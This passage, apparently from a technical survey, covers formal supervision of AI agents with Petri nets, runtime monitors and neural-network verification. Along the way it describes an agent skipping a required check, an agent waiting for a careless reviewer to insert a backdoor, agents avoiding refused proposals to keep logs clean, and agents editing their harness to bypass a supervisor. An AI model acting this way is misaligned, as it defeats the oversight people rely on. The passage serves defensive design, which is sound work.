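A patch with a backdoor can pass the tests, get human approval and go live without breaking any rule of the net. Gu and Zhu leave such cases to a validator, a separate part of the harness that checks the content of each call, but do not analyse how well it works. No program can judge every patch correctly, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever does a particular forbidden thing.

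A more detailed model of the loop makes part of the harm visible. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from autonomous driving. One tool estimates how the camera moved, and another uses the estimate to separate moving objects from the background. The rules require the estimate to be checked before anything uses it. In a recorded run, an agent skipped that check and validated only the format of the final result. Each call was permitted, but the result depended on an unchecked estimate, and a planner that relied on it might treat a pedestrian as background.

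A Petri net can prevent the next tool from using an unchecked estimate if the estimate is a token in a place called *unchecked*, and only the check can move it to the place from which that tool takes its input. VIGIL instead examines the sequence of calls so far and uses a solver to check whether the next call would break a rule. It translates written rules into formal ones, so engineers do not have to program a monitor for each tool.

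On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. This is well short of a proof. The missed violations probably come from errors in translating rules and tool calls, because the solver checks formal rules exactly. VIGIL also cannot detect what happens inside a script that the agent runs as a single call, and neither could a coloured Petri net.

Some harms remain because nobody can write a rule against them in advance. Designers can limit the damage of any single action, for example by releasing a patch to a few users first. They can also make the action reversible for a while, but neither measure proves that the action is harmless.

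### Goals and reasoning

The net doesn't represent the agent's goals or reasoning. Suppose one release agent wants to ship good software, while another is waiting for a careless reviewer so that it can slip in a backdoor. As long as they make the same proposals, their markings are the same, so the safety proof works for both but can't help anyone tell them apart.

The difference matters when deciding whether to give the agent more freedom. A long record of safe behaviour under a supervisor is poor evidence that the agent would behave safely without one, since the supervisor would have produced a safe record with any agent. Shielded learning has the same problem, because a shielded agent may never learn to avoid the actions the shield replaces.

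Refused proposals are more informative than the actions an agent carries out. Gu and Zhu's harness logs every proposal, so the designers can see what the agent tried to do as well as what it did. But an agent that expects a refusal may not make the proposal, and the log would then show nothing. Researchers need methods that examine the model itself to learn what an agent is aiming for, and neither Petri nets nor statecharts provide them.

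### When the system changes

Retraining the model does not affect the safety proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the policy, but changing the tools does. Suppose the designers of the six-place release agent add a *hotfix* transition for emergencies. It takes one token from idle and one from budget, and puts one into running and one into spent. Both place invariants still hold, so there is at most one call at a time and at most three in total. But the agent can now make calls that no human has approved. The inequality that limits executions to the number of approvals still holds, but it doesn't include hotfixes.

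The designers therefore have to recheck every requirement and whether its formula still expresses what they want. If they computed the supervisor from a list of markings, they have to recompute it.

Changing the net in the middle of a task needs its own check, even if the old and new nets are both safe. Suppose an approval allows deployment to a test server in the old net but to production in the new one. If the harness switches nets while a token is in the `approved` place, the agent can use an approval for the test server to deploy to production. The new net allows this marking, but the marking no longer matches what the human agreed to.

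The harness can prevent this by treating the switch as a controllable event and refusing it until the places `approved` and `running` are both empty. It could also discard old approvals. *Model-Based Development of Dynamically Adaptive Software* (Zhang and Cheng, 2006) uses Petri nets for such problems and models the change separately from the program's normal behaviour.

An agent that rewrites its own prompt or retrains itself changes only its policy, so the proof still holds. An agent that can edit the harness, the net or the list of permitted transitions can bypass the supervisor and invalidate the proof, so it must not be able to edit the files that define the harness.

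### Modelling the learner

A model of the agent's likely behaviour would allow stronger claims, such as the probability that it finishes within ten steps. For a small network, researchers can test many input sequences, build a finite automaton that gives the same answers, and run a model checker on the automaton. The result applies to the network only if the automaton and the network agree on every sequence that matters, and tests can confirm agreement on only finitely many.

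A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. If some choices have no known probability, such as those of an attacker, a Markov decision process leaves them open, so that a checker can calculate the worst case. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, work out when such a model can describe an agent. Much depends on the agent's memory:

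- With a fixed amount of memory, a finite model is possible, and existing probabilistic checkers can analyse it.
- If the agent's memory is a stack of unfinished subtasks, there are still established methods for analysing it.
- With unlimited memory that the agent can read and write freely, some questions become undecidable.

An agent that saves notes to a file and reads them later belongs to the last group, unless the harness limits the size of the file.

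The model's states must also keep every distinction that affects what can happen next. Koohestani and colleagues require that exactly the same moves be possible from any two real situations that share a state. This is realistic when a harness controls which moves are possible. Matching the probabilities is harder, because the agent would also have to make each choice as often in one situation as in the other. A language model may react very differently to two bug reports that the harness assigns to the same state.

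Some tools learn the probabilities from logs. Gu and Zhu mention ProbGuard, which monitors a learned Markov chain while the agent runs. Suppose an agent proposes a premature deployment in 2 out of 1,000 logged rounds. The chain predicts a 3.9% chance of at least one such proposal in a 20-round task, which can help designers estimate how many refusals to expect.

If a hidden instruction raises the rate to 98% per round, a premature proposal is practically certain, and the prediction is worthless. A new version of the model or a different kind of task can also invalidate the prediction. A chain that counts past moves gives zero probability to any type of behaviour that has never appeared in the logs. New data would eventually correct the estimate, but perhaps only after the behaviour has caused harm.

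A learned model of the agent is therefore better for saving time, as in Gu and Zhu's rule for reducing refused calls, than for guaranteeing safety.

### Verifying the network itself

Researchers can verify small networks directly, without modelling the policy. They mostly do this for controllers of physical systems, which read measurements at fixed intervals and return a command. A tool starts with a set of possible situations, such as all positions and speeds within certain ranges. It calculates a set that contains every command the network could give, then uses the equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every situation that could follow. It repeats this for each interval. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region, the controller is safe from all of the infinitely many starting points.

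The calculated sets are slightly too large, and the excess can grow with each interval. If a set overlaps the unsafe region, the tool can't always determine whether the system could actually enter that region. It can then divide the starting situations into smaller sets and repeat the calculation, which takes longer.

Direct verification can prove that a controller reaches its goal, which the any-policy argument cannot. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on neural-network controllers (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 problems. In one, a network has to steer a wheeled vehicle into a small target area within ten seconds. Three of the tools each took 7 to 11 seconds to prove that it succeeds from every starting point in a given range.

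Another problem is a simplified version of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It uses nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and gives the pilot a new advisory every second. The pilot's aircraft is descending, with another aircraft about 130 feet below. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. Each advisory leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration, so the researchers examined a pilot who always picks the middle value and one who always picks the most dangerous.

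| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Most dangerous acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | safe | safe |
| 22.5 | safe | unsafe |
| 25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

Even a proof about the network itself depends on assumptions about the human in the loop and about timing. A pendulum controller passed when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds but failed under the continuous updates that the tool immrax assumes.

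The networks in this comparison have at most about 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, but some problems remain difficult even at this size. One is to prove that a spacecraft approaching another never exceeds a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. The controller seemed to work in simulations, but neither of the two tools applied to this problem could prove it for the full range of starting points. The tools reached essentially the same verdicts as in 2025, although one had become much faster on several problems.

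Training can make a learned controller easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers for a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, an ordinary one and one trained on whole sets of situations instead of single points. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one.

Tools can handle larger networks if they ignore the loop and check only a single decision. The largest network in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Tools check whether small changes to some of the pixels can change its answer. The competition also includes two transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but they have only two and three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify.

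Besides their size, language models are hard to verify because the tools need a precise description of the allowed inputs and outputs, such as a range of speeds or a limit on the change in each pixel. Nobody has a description that covers every bug report a release agent might read, or every patch that would be a good answer. A proof about a network also applies only to the weights the tool examined, so it has to be repeated after every round of training.
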